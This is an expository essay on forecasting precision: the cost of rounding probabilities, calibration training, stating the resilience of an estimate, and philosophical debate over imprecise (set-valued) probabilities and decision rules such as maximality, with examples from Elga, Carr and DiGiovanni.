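Rounding did the most damage to the best forecasters, though the largest percentage increases in their scores are a bit misleading. Superforecasters were often nearly certain and right, so many of their scores were close to zero, where even a small rise is a large percentage increase. With seven equal bands, a correct forecast of 97% becomes 93%, which makes the score almost six times as high but adds only 0.004. The official phrases harmed superforecasters less than equal bands did because the official "almost certain" band is narrow and leaves 97% about where it was.

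For everyone else, the official phrases did almost no harm. They worsened a score of 0.153 by 0.7%, or about 0.001, whereas Friedman's two-minute briefing later improved national security officials' scores by 0.017. The researchers are right that the phrases consistently lose information, but a typical forecaster has much more to gain from being less sure. Using only two or three bands, however, loses a lot of information.

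Rounding improved accuracy in one case. Among forecasts in the top and bottom of the seven equal bands, it improved the median score across all forecasters by 0.5% on the Brier score and 7.5% on the logarithmic score. It lowered forecasts of 100% to 93%, and events that the project's volunteers had called certain happened only 84% of the time. But rounding helped by making overconfident people more cautious, and they could have got that benefit without wide bands by giving less extreme probabilities.

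An earlier analysis of the project's forecasts used finer steps. Rounding to the nearest 10 points made superforecasters' forecasts significantly less accurate, but rounding to the nearest 5 did not. Ordinary forecasters did not do significantly worse even with steps of 10. This supports Alexander's claim that a superforecaster's 23% is better than 20%, but nobody seems to have shown that it is better than 25%.

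A study would struggle to show that, because the difference would be tiny even if the last digit were perfectly accurate. Replacing a calibrated probability $p$ with $m$ raises the expected Brier score by $(p-m)^2$. If someone's forecasts are spread evenly over bands of width $w$, the average increase is

$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2} x^2\,dx = \frac{w^2}{12}.$$

Rounding calibrated forecasts to the middle of equal-width bands adds an average of 0.021 to the Brier score with two bands and 0.0017 with seven, if the forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The loss is 0.0008 with steps of 10 percentage points and 0.0002 with steps of 5. Halving the width divides the loss by four, so the last digit of a percentage barely improves the score, though it takes no extra effort to write down.

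Rounding can matter more when someone uses the number in later calculations. If the chance of a famine is 12% and an aid worker rounds it to 10%, every later estimate of the lives that prevention would save is a sixth too low. If the true chance of a disaster is one in a million, rounding to the nearest percentage point gives 0%.

Collins, in Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*, reports that forecasters who used single percentage points were more accurate than those who stuck to fives, who in turn beat those who stuck to tens. But this may only be because careful people tend both to forecast well and to use finer numbers. After allowing for skill, effort and training, Friedman and colleagues found that people who gave finer numbers were no better at making fine distinctions. Education and numeracy didn't help predict that ability either.

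The study leaves several things untested. Because every volunteer answered in percentages, the study shows how much information is lost when someone makes a percentage less precise, but not what the same people would have said in words, or whether stating a number made them more confident. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. The results were similar for shorter and longer forecasts within the tournament, but no question ran for many years. The volunteers forecast only future events, whereas intelligence analysts also have to judge present facts, such as whether a country is building a bomb.

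The method also treats a band as equivalent to its midpoint. This is right for people who think every value in the band is equally likely. But some people who give a band mean that they have no best estimate within it, and the study can't measure what they lose.

### Teaching people to give better numbers

The Good Judgment Project also ran a large experiment on training. In each of four tournaments lasting about nine months, it randomly assigned volunteers to a course of at most an hour or to no course. The content, which changed over the years, covered how to use reference classes, when to average several estimates, and which biases to expect, including overconfidence. The table gives the results from *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), converted to the usual Brier scale from 0 to 1.

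| Tournament | People | Score without training | Score with training | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 384 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 10–11% |
| Year 2 | 399 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 12% |
| Year 3 | 213 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 6% |
| Year 4 | 233 | 0.19 | 0.175 | 7% |

The trained volunteers were ahead at the beginning of each tournament and still ahead at the end, so the benefit of an hour's course lasted for months. It also carried over to questions about Syria, Russian missiles and many other subjects. Simply taking part in an earlier year didn't significantly improve people's scores.

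The analysis left out people who had answered 30 questions or fewer, so the groups it compared were no longer exactly those assigned at random. It also doesn't show which part of the course worked. In the fourth year, trained volunteers could mark which principles they had used for each forecast, and the forecasts based on reference classes were the most accurate. But people may use reference classes mostly when a question has an obvious one, and such questions may be easier.

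These figures measure overall accuracy, which includes more than calibration. Across the project, volunteers were about 3 points overconfident, and training and teamwork together cut this to 1 point.

Other calibration training is usually more expensive. It tends to combine expert teaching with personal feedback, as Kelly and Mandel did in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. The feedback also requires a long record of answers from each person.

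The easier alternatives have not worked well. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites studies in which neither learning the right answer after each question nor rewards based on proper scoring rules improved people's calibration. The cinema expert, who learned every attendance figure, hardly improved either.

The same paper reports an experiment with a form of teaching that takes fewer resources. Three hundred novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each, then judged another 100 and saw an AI system's prediction after each. Finally, they judged a new set without help, with a possible bonus based on their Brier score.

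The AI was right about 94% of the time. The researchers showed its predictions to three groups in different forms. One group saw the original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because the AI had learned from human judgements. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and therefore mostly close to 0% or 100%. The last group saw only "cancer" or "not cancer".

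Calibration error (the calibration term in the Brier score) fell from about 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the overcautious probabilities and hardly changed in the other two. All three groups became about 3 percentage points better at telling the cells apart, so that improvement can't explain the difference.

The participants seem to have learned to be less sure in general rather than to recognize which cells called for more doubt. This helped because they had started out far too sure. The same lesson would worsen the forecasts of an underconfident person, like one of the Canadian analysts Mandel and Barnes studied. The test came in the same session as the practice, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a week or help with anything other than blood cells.

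There is a little more evidence that such training carries over. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* describes 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of general training modestly reduced their overconfidence and improved their Brier scores. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found only partial carry-over in 1980. Together, these studies suggest that people can quickly learn a general habit of caution and apply it to other subjects, though none tested it on questions whose answers are decades away.

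### Saying how far a number might move

Alexander agrees that people hold their probabilities about AI more lightly than their probabilities about Mars, and those more lightly than tomorrow's weather forecast. He thinks a number is still the best way to state a lightly held opinion.

One proposal is for a speaker to give an exact number together with its *resilience*, meaning how little she would expect it to move with more evidence. Listeners then know how firmly she holds the estimate without having to ask. She might say that the chance of a famine declaration in South Sudan this year is 12%, but that she would expect her estimate to move by 6 points if she spent another five hours on the question. Or she might say that she is 95% sure that a panel of superforecasters would put the chance between 0% and 45%.

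Two people can give the same probability with very different resilience. Suppose Ann and Ben each give a new surgical technique a 50% chance of working on the next patient. Neither knows its true success rate, so each spreads their belief over the possible rates. A convenient way to describe such beliefs is a *Beta distribution*, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and an average of $a/(a+b)$. Each success adds 1 to $a$, and each failure adds 1 to $b$.

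Ann's beliefs are Beta(2, 2), as if she had started out thinking every rate equally likely and then seen one success and one failure. Ben's are Beta(200, 200), as if he had started the same way and seen 199 of each. If the next operation succeeds, Ann's estimate of the success rate rises to 3/5 and Ben's to 201/401.

| | Ann, Beta(2, 2) | Ben, Beta(200, 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% |
| After one success | 60% | 50.1% |
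| After ten successes in a row | 86% | 51.2% |
| Average change on learning the true success rate | 19 points | 2 points |

Ann can therefore say "50%, but I'd expect to move by about 19 points if I learned the true rate". A hospital can see from this that it should collect more data before relying on her figure. She can't expect to move in a particular direction, because if she expected to end up higher, she should raise her number now.

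That fact also makes it possible to calculate what the extra evidence is worth. Suppose someone's probability is $p$ now and will be $q$ once she has the evidence, where $q$ is on average equal to $p$. If she is calibrated, her expected Brier score is $p(1-p)$ without the evidence and the average of $q(1-q)$ with it. The improvement is

$$p(1-p) - E[q(1-q)] = E[(q-p)^2],$$

the average squared distance that she moves. If five hours of research would move the famine forecast from 12% to either 6% or 18%, the research would improve the expected score by 0.06², or 0.0036. Rounding 12% to 10% makes it worse by 0.0004. So the digit is worth keeping, but the research is worth nine times as much.

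Listeners can also check claims about resilience. If the forecaster does spend the five hours, she can compare how much her estimate changed with how much she had expected it to change. After many such checks, she would have a record of how accurate her resilience claims were, much like a calibration record.

Resilience, however, depends on which evidence the speaker has in mind. If Ann and Ben were going to learn the outcome of the next operation instead of the technique's success rate, they would both revise their forecasts by 50 points. Resilience also differs from weight of evidence. Someone asked whether the number of stars in the galaxy is even should say 50%, and no amount of reading would be likely to change that, even though she has no evidence about it. Stating resilience is also often a waste of time. Someone going into town should not say that she will be back in 13 minutes but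 would expect to revise this by 3 minutes after an hour's thought.

Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts report probability and confidence separately. Probability is the chance that a claim is true, and confidence is how sound a basis the analyst thinks she has for judging that chance. As Friedman and colleagues explain, most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, with high confidence.

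American intelligence reports use separate terms for probability and for confidence in the evidence, but analysts often mix them up. In 2017, an official assessment concluded that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had interfered in the previous year's US election to help Donald Trump. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation had "high confidence" in this, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The report's guidelines listed fourteen terms for probability, but its main judgements used none of them. Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim less likely or only had weaker evidence for it.

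Both proposals would fix this if analysts always gave the probability as well. Confidence levels are easier to say and remember, but "moderate confidence" leaves the reader to guess whether the number might move by 5 points or 30. A statement of resilience specifies this, and later events can show it to be wrong. It is probably better when someone has to decide whether to pay for more evidence. For a short briefing, a percentage and a confidence level may be enough.

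### From the next few months to the distant future

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. Some defenders of exact probabilities think this record supports using such probabilities for much harder questions too.

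DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, quotes Gregory Lewis, who points out that people are not clueless about geopolitics, murky as it is, since their exact estimates beat chance. Lewis thinks similar reasoning should also give better-than-nothing guesses about which actions do more good than others, because the challenges are alike.

DiGiovanni replies that beating chance is the wrong comparison, because someone who won't be more exact than "between 40% and 60%" isn't picking numbers at random. He accepts that superforecasters would lose information if they gave very wide ranges for ordinary world events. But he denies that this settles how exact anyone should be about how today's choices will affect the distant future, such as one shaped by AI systems far more capable than people. Nobody has direct evidence that superforecasters are calibrated about such effects.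 To use their record, we need to judge how much of their skill carries over, and he thinks that judgment may itself have to be very vague.

He adds that decisions about the far future depend on many uncertain quantities at once, so a little vagueness in each can make the answer very vague. For example, if a plan works only if five things go right, and each has a chance of between 40% and 60%, the plan's chance is between 1% and 8%. Evidence that two decimal places are informative also doesn't show that a third or fourth is, and forecasts of rare events may depend on those extra digits.

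Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention a possible answer, that all events are unique in some way and whether an event looks unique depends on the reference class. Superforecasters had never seen the elections and ceasefires they predicted, so every success involved carrying over some skill from other cases. It is therefore unreasonable to say that a record in one field is no evidence of skill in another, but we can't infer from this how fast the skill fades as questions get less familiar.

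The limited evidence suggests that forecasting skill can fade quickly. On the early questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which concerned far more ordinary events than extinction, superforecasters did no better on average than simple extrapolation.

If a forecaster's skill may not carry over, rounding her forecast doesn't help, because "about 10%" has no more support than 12%. Forecasters usually correct for doubtful skill by moving the forecast towards the base rate, but a question with no good reference class has no agreed base rate. She can still say 12% and add that it has very little resilience. But that statement would also be a guess for a question about the next century, because she can't learn from experience how far her estimates tend to move, as she could for ordinary questions.

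## Using a set of probabilities instead of one

A forecaster who can't defend 12%, or even an estimate of how far it might move, could decline to hold any single number. Some philosophers and statisticians think this is the only reasonable response to very poor evidence. In their view, a person's beliefs can consist of a set of probability functions. They call this *imprecise probability*, and its best-known defenders are Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce.

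A probability function gives a number to every claim that someone has an opinion about, and the numbers obey the usual rules of probability, including additivity. A person's beliefs can instead be represented by a set of these functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members all have exact opinions. The person believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' probabilities for rain run from 30% to 70%, the person thinks rain is at least 30% likely but has no view on whether it is more likely than not.

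When new evidence arrives, the person updates every probability in the set by Bayes' theorem. Suppose the barometer falls, which is twice as likely if rain is coming as if it isn't. This doubles the odds of rain for each probability in the set. The lowest rises from 30% (odds of 3:7) to 46% (6:7), and the highest from 70% (7:3) to 82% (14:3).

People usually report only the range of probabilities for each event, but the set contains more information. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of drawing yellow. From those ranges alone, "blue or yellow" could have almost any probability, but every member of the set gives the two colours a total probability of 2/3.

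Sets of probabilities can also arise from exact numbers. If someone gives a strike a 60% chance and a storm a 70% chance, but doesn't know how the two are related, the chance of both could be anything from 30% to 60%. Multiplying the two numbers to get 42% assumes that the strike and the storm are independent.

Sets are also useful for groups. Suppose two experts agree that the strike and the storm are unrelated, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities for both events happening are 1/9 and 4/9, which average 5/18. But the average probability of each event is 1/2, so if the events were unrelated, the chance of both would be 1/4. Averaging their opinions therefore implies that the strike and the storm are related, which both experts deny. Keeping the two opinions as a set avoids this.

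### What the range does not mean

Defenders of sets of probabilities think that even someone with unlimited computing power should sometimes have no exact number, because the evidence doesn't support one. DiGiovanni rejects reading a range such as 30% to 70% as a confidence interval around a true figure that the speaker hasn't worked out yet, because that implies that a right number exists and that more thought would reveal it.

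A person with a set of probabilities doesn't weight its members, so the range doesn't summarize a distribution over probabilities, and she has no average to report. Ann, by contrast, spread her belief over a surgical technique's possible success rates, so she could average them and say 50%. Having a set also differs from having a single probability with low resilience, since someone who would easily revise her 12% still has 12% as her present opinion.

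Someone with a single probability for rain must say that rain is more likely than no rain, less likely, or equally likely, while someone whose range is 30% to 70% can answer "none of these". Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains. A person at 50% will buy it for anything under $50 and sell it for anything over $50, so she is willing to trade at any price. A person with the range will buy below $30 and sell above $70, but may refuse to do either at prices in between.

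### The argument from arbitrariness

The main argument for sets is that on some questions any exact number would be arbitrary. The standard example comes from *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010), which argues against using sets. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is it that the next object will be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics on such bags, and there is no symmetry between the outcomes to justify 50%.

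DiGiovanni's example is whether a pause in AI development would make a global catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety researchers and governments time to prepare, but it might also come too early to help or give less careful developers the lead. He imagines someone who has weighed all this carefully and still can't say which effect is more likely. If forced to guess, they would say a pause would help, but the answer feels arbitrary. DiGiovanni concludes that if the evidence doesn't favour one way of weighing the considerations over another, a person has no reason to adopt the probability that any one of those ways produces.

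A weaker version of the argument relies on absurdly precise decimals. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847. One reader replied that this figure is no less accurate than 0.5 and sounds wrong only because so many digits suggest a very firm estimate. The reader is right, because if 0.5 is the best credence, the extra digits worsen the friend's expected Brier score by only 0.000025. The argument is much stronger for the stranger's bag, where someone might as easily say 18% as 54%.

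### When a little evidence changes nothing

DiGiovanni has a test for telling suspended judgement from a credence of 50%. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Suppose you count their opinion as slight evidence that a pause would help, and the number then rises to 40,000. Someone at exactly 50% should now lean towards thinking that a pause would help, but someone who had no idea before probably still has no idea. Philosophers call this small improvement *mild sweetening*. People often react the same way to choices between very different things. For example, someone torn between two careers seldom settles the matter because one pays slightly more.

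A set of probabilities reproduces this reaction. Suppose the probabilities that a pause would help range from 30% to 70%, and the extra signatures are 1.1 times as likely if it would help as if it would not. The range then becomes 32% to 72%, which still includes probabilities on both sides of 50%. To bring them all above 50%, the evidence would have to be more than 2.3 times as likely if a pause would help.

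This affects how useful research is. Someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads on its next toss gains from watching even one practice toss. But a study that could at most double or halve the odds is no use to someone with a range of 30% to 70%, because the range would include 50% whatever the study found. DiGiovanni thinks some research on AI may be futile for this reason, since it can settle only the easier parts of a question.

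But the test isn't conclusive. Someone may feel unmoved even though she has an exact credence, which rose from 46% to 48%, because she can't tell by introspection which side of 50% it was on. Levi distinguished people who don't know their own credences from people who have no exact credence, but the two can feel the same.

### Choosing with a set

Someone with one probability function can choose the option with the highest expected value. Someone with a set needs another rule, and DiGiovanni starts from *maximality*. It tells people to prefer option X to option Y only if X has the higher expected value under every function in the set:

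$$X \succ Y \quad\text{only if}\quad E_p(X) > E_p(Y)\ \text{ for every } p \in P.$$

If the probability functions in the set rank the two options differently, either option is permissible. The main alternative is a cautious rule, under which people find each option's lowest expected value across the set and choose the option for which that value is highest.

The urn with 30 red marbles shows how the two rules differ. Daniel Ellsberg used it in 1961 to test whether people choose as if they had exact probabilities. The table gives the expected value of four bets that each pay $100.

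| Bet wins if the marble is | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| red | $33 | $33 |
| blue | $0 | $67 |
| red or yellow | $33 | $100 |
| blue or yellow | $67 | $67 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both choices, because preferring red to blue means thinking that red is more likely, and adding yellow to both sides can't reverse that. The cautious rule leads to these choices, since the lowest expected winnings are $33 against $0 in the first and $67 against $33 in the second. Maximality allows them, but it also allows the opposite choices.

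It is less clear that these people hold sets of probabilities. They might suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn, which is sensible in real life, and a single probability function can represent that suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than people usually assume.

A strange drawback of the cautious rule is that it can make free information unwelcome. The philosopher Roger White describes a fair coin whose usual markings are painted over. Someone has written a claim you know nothing about on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The coin lands with the claim facing up. If you were sure the claim was true, you would know the coin had landed heads, and if you were sure it was false, you would know it had landed tails. So your probability for heads should now equal your probability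 for the claim, which ranges from 0% to 100%. The same thing happens if the denial faces up.

Suppose you can have either $40 or a ticket worth $100 if the coin landed heads. Before looking at the coin, you value the ticket at $50 and take it. After looking, the ticket's lowest expected value is $0, so the cautious rule tells you to take the $40. You know this in advance, so you would rather not look. Philosophers call the widening of the range of probabilities *dilation*. Defenders reply that each committee member has responded properly to real evidence. That is true, but a person who gave the unknown claim 50% would have stayed at 50% and kept the better option.

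### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for making choices with a set of probabilities is acceptable. He describes two bets on the same claim, offered one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. You know in advance that you will be offered both and will learn nothing in between. Elga's example uses a range of 10% to 80%, but 30% to 70% would work as well.

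| | Expected value at 30% | Expected value at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $7.50 | −$2.50 |
| Bet B | −$2.50 | $7.50 |
| Both | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

Someone with a single probability accepts A if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so she always accepts at least one. Under maximality, a person with the range may refuse A, because it loses money on average at 70%, and then refuse B, because it loses money on average at 30%. If she refuses both, she gives up a certain $5.

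Elga considers several repairs. The bettor could value every bet at the middle of her range, but then the most she would pay for a ticket that could pay $100 would be exactly $50, and defenders of sets wanted to avoid that kind of precision. Alternatively, her choices could narrow her beliefs, so that refusing A would raise her lowest probability to 60% and lead her to accept B. Elga replies that by the same rule, someone who put on a rain poncho would have to become confident of rain.

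She could also plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga compares a day when she refuses A and then considers B with a day when nobody offers her A and she considers only B. When she considers B, her money and her beliefs about the claim are the same on both days. Elga asks why, if money is all she cares about, she should have to accept B on the first day but not the second.

Elga's claim that no rule works was too strong. Several philosophers pointed out that at least one rule for choosing with sets of probabilities forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, however, that rule gives odd advice in other cases. Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both.

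Even the cautious rule may survive Elga's objection. Elga lists it among the rules that can lead people to refuse both bets, but Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, writes that it escapes the objection. They seem to have different people in mind. Someone who judges each bet separately refuses both, because the worst case each time is a loss of $2.50. Someone who looks ahead takes both, because she knows that once she has taken A she will want B, which turns a possible loss into a certain gain.

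Looking ahead also helps with maximality. "Accept both" has a higher expected value than "refuse both" under every probability function in the set, so anyone who chooses among whole plans will rule out refusing both. She still has to stick to the plan, as Elga objects, and that is harder if the offers come unannounced and months apart. A person with one probability doesn't need a plan, which is a real but small advantage for someone who has no good reason to pick any particular number.

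A defender can also point out that Elga's argument would apply to much more than probabilities. People who can't compare two careers or two friendships can make a series of permissible choices that leaves them worse off, yet few philosophers conclude that everyone must be able to rank careers or friendships exactly.

### The endpoints are arbitrary too

If 54% is an arbitrary probability for more toothpaste, then 20% to 80% seems just as arbitrary. Carr asks why the top of the range should be 80% instead of 80.001%. A defender of ranges could say that several ranges are permissible, but then a critic could say the same about exact numbers. The defender could also use 0% to 100% whenever she doesn't know the objective chances, but then she would have no opinion about almost anything.

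The endpoints of a range can decide what someone should do. Elga's bet B is worth taking if the claim is more than 40% likely. Under maximality, the bet is optional for someone whose range starts at 39%, but someone whose range starts at 41% must take it. A person with a single probability faces the same problem near 40%, so using a range only moves the sensitivity from that probability to the endpoint.

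DiGiovanni accepts that the endpoints are partly arbitrary, but thinks that ranges are still less arbitrary than single numbers. He adds that the true boundaries are vague, and that a set is a simplified model of them. Carr replies that if the boundaries fade out gradually, we need to give some members of the set more weight than others. We would naturally interpret those weights as how strongly the person believes that each probability is the one her evidence supports. But then she has exact credences about what her evidence supports, and the weighted average of the probabilities gives her a single number to act on.

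DiGiovanni replies that people often can't say what the weights should be, and that treating all the members equally doesn't give a single answer. Suppose a plan needs two unrelated steps, each with a chance somewhere between 20% and 80%. The plan's chance is then between 4% and 64%, with a midpoint of 34%. But taking the midpoint for each step first gives 50% × 50%, or 25%, and the evidence doesn't show which calculation is right.

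Carr proposes that people can have exact credences while being unsure whether those credences are the rational ones. She uses this to answer a challenge from Joyce. Someone who treats every bias of an unknown coin as equally likely must think that the chance of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is exactly 17/101, slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether this person knows enough to call it a mistake to bet $100 on the die instead. Carr says they don't. They can have a credence of 17/101 and still be unsure that their evidence justifies it. The two bets differ by only about 17 cents in expected value, so the person needn't care much which one to take.

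I think Carr shows that people with poor evidence don't have to use a set of probabilities. But she admits that her view doesn't help anyone choose a single probability for the stranger's bag, so declining to choose one isn't a mistake either.

### Evidence that never moves the range

If a person's ignorance is complete, evidence may have no effect on her range. Suppose that she knows nothing about a coin's bias, so her set includes every Beta distribution, the family that described Ann's and Ben's beliefs. After 100 heads in a row, a member that started at Beta($a$, $b$) gives the next toss this chance of heads:

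$$\frac{a+100}{a+b+100}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, this is 99%. But her set also includes Beta(1, 1,000,000), which now gives heads a chance of about 1 in 10,000. However many heads she sees, some member of the set still gives heads a chance near 0%, and another gave it a chance near 100% from the start. The range therefore stays at 0% to 100%, although anyone watching would be almost sure of heads. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*, and Vallinder argues that it is a general problem for sets that include everything compatible with the evidence.

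One can avoid inertia by leaving out the distributions that change least in response to evidence. The table compares the full set with one that includes only distributions whose $a$ and $b$ sum to 4, as Ann's do.

| Heads in a row | Every Beta distribution | Only those with $a + b = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 1 | 0% to 100% | 20% to 100% |
| 10 | 0% to 100% | 71% to 100% |
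| 100 | 0% to 100% | 96% to 100% |

Both sets give the same initial range of probabilities for the next toss, but the smaller set lets her learn. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia is not a problem for a large class of sets.

The choice of 4 is hard to justify. If she chose 40, she would learn much more slowly, and she has no evidence about the coin that favours either number. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this as a dilemma for people who want their beliefs to reflect only their evidence, because escaping inertia seems to require assumptions that the evidence doesn't supply.

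Another remedy is to drop members of the set that predicted the evidence very poorly. The Beta(1, 1,000,000) prior assigned 100 heads in a row a probability of about $10^{-442}$, whereas the uniform prior assigned it 1/101. It seems odd to treat both equally afterwards. But ordinary updating removes only members that assigned the evidence a probability of zero, so this remedy requires a new rule and a cutoff.

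Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, discusses a puzzle in which someone sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it eventually settles into a repeating pattern. She succeeds if her credence eventually reaches the correct side of 50% and stays there. Gordon Belot proved that anyone who has a single probability function and remains open to changing her mind must be certain in advance that she will succeed. This is overconfident, because she would fail on a great many strings.

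Weatherson thinks people who use sets of probabilities can avoid this certainty. In one of his examples, the string consists entirely of 0s, and however many of them the person sees, some member of her set still gives a high probability to the string being random. She is modest only because evidence can't persuade her, which is very close to inertia. Weatherson therefore also wants it to be possible for evidence to make a hypothesis probable according to every member of the set.

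### Whether ranges are more accurate

In 2017 Miriam Schoenfield proved, under fairly general assumptions, that for any range of probabilities assigned to a claim and its denial, some single probability is at least as accurate whether the claim is true or false. So someone who thinks belief should aim at accuracy can't defend ranges in these cases by arguing that they are more accurate when evidence is poor.

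To prove this, suppose a coin has been tossed and someone's range for heads is 30% to 50%. Suppose also that every belief gets an accuracy score from 0 to 1, and that a small change in a single probability changes its score only slightly. If the coin landed heads, a single probability's score rises from 0 to 1 as the probability rises from 0% to 100%, so some probability scores the same as the range. If that probability scored worse than the range when the coin landed tails, the range would be more accurate for tails and equally accurate for heads. Schoenfield assumes that no belief can beat a coherent single probability in that way, so the probability must score at least as well as the range if the coin landed tails too.

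*Imprecise credences can increase accuracy wrt. claims about expected frequencies*, a reply by Rafal Urbaniak, argues that ranges have an advantage when we score more than the result of one toss. Suppose one of two coins is picked at random, one with a 30% chance of heads and the other with 50%. Someone who uses a single probability would say 40% for heads. But over many tosses of the chosen coin, the share of heads will approach 30% or 50%, not 40%. Urbaniak proposes that people shouldn't hold a credence if they know the long-run share won't match it. Under that rule, the person who says 40% is committed to false claims about the long run, unlike someone whose set contains 30% and 50%.

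But the rule seems wrong. The precise person can say 40% for the next toss and also say that the long-run share is equally likely to be 30% or 50%, without believing anything false or inconsistent. Urbaniak's rule would also forbid the exact 50% that Joyce accepts for his urn of matched biased coins.

How to measure a range's accuracy is also in dispute. Carr points out in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* that when asked how far a café is from Central Park, people give the distance to the nearest edge of the park. If we measure a range's distance from the truth in the same way, 0% to 100% is always perfectly accurate because it contains the truth. Everyone should then use that range for anything uncertain, which amounts to having no opinion about it.

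Carr finds that scoring beliefs by their distance from the objective chance, instead of the outcome, can support the ranges that Joyce and others want. The method first requires the set to include every chance compatible with the evidence, then removes whatever makes it wider than necessary. For a coin whose chance of heads could be 20%, 50% or 80%, this gives a range of 20% to 80%. If the excess is removed first, the best answer is a single probability of 50%, so the method favours a range partly because it puts inclusion first.

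### Checking a range against what happens

A forecaster who gives ranges can still be tested on many forecasts. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proposes that we add up the low ends of the ranges and the high ends separately. The forecasts pass if the number of events that happen lies between the two sums:

$$\sum_i \underline{p}_i \;\le\; \sum_i y_i \;\le\; \sum_i \overline{p}_i.$$

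Here $\underline{p}_i$ and $\overline{p}_i$ are the lower and upper ends of each range, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone gives ten events a 20% to 40% chance each, between two and four of them should happen.

Ten forecasts are a weak test, however. If the events are unrelated and each has a 30% chance, the forecaster will fail about three times in ten by bad luck. If each has a 50% chance, she will still pass more than a third of the time. With a hundred such forecasts, she will pass about 98% of the time if the chance is 30%, but only about 3% of the time if it is 50%.

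Another problem, which Höltgen acknowledges, is that someone who says "0% to 100%" every time always passes the test, however much data there is. For single numbers, the Brier score separates forecasters who only state the base rate from those who know more. A similar score for ranges, penalising width as well as misses, would be useful.

A scoring rule that rewards forecasters for honestly reporting a range would be hard to find. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane to show that no strictly proper score exists for imprecise probabilities. Schoenfield's result suggests why. If some single number always scores at least as well as the range, a forecaster who wants a good score has no reason to state the range.

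So it is harder to hold people accountable for ranges than for single numbers. Ranges can still help someone make decisions. If each of the ten events would earn her $100, she can expect a total between $200 and $400. Höltgen suggests that a cautious person could plan around the lower figure.

### Too little guidance

When ranges are wide, maximality may permit almost anything. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen gives the example of choosing between two charities. According to *Summary: Maximal Cluelessness*, the Against Malaria Foundation saves a child's life for about every $5,000 it receives, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant one ill child's wish. The choice looks easy for anyone who wants to do as much good as possible.

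But saving children from malaria may also affect population size, and through it economic growth, wild animals, natural resources and the pace of invention. Mogensen argues that these effects probably matter far more than the lives saved now, and that we have very little idea whether they are good or bad. Suppose a life saved counts as 1 and a wish as almost nothing, and the expected difference in distant effects ranges from −10 to +10 across the probabilities in your set. Then the malaria charity is better by somewhere between −9 and +11, so maximality permits either donation. If the malaria charity saved twice as many lives, the range would be −8 to +12, and maximality would still permit either.

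Some philosophers think this shows that something is wrong with such sets. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees that distant effects are unlikely to cancel out, but represents our ignorance about them as a single credence that new evidence could easily change. Someone who takes this view can still act on her best guess. If she guesses that the difference in distant effects is about zero, she should give to the malaria charity.

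DiGiovanni defends using a set of probabilities. Maximality gives clear guidance about ordinary aims, because every sensible probability function makes it safer to use the pavement than to walk into traffic without looking. He thinks maximality gives so little guidance about the charities because the donor is trying to improve the total value of everything that will ever happen. She can suspend judgement about that total and choose for other reasons, such as a duty to prevent serious suffering now.

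For the charities, this restores the obvious answer, since saving a child is a good reason in itself. It is less helpful to people whose only reason for a policy is its effect on the distant future, as DiGiovanni seems to accept. A single extreme probability function in the set can stop maximality from ruling an option out, so the result depends on which functions someone chooses to include, and Carr's question about the endpoints matters much more here.

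### Outcomes nobody has listed

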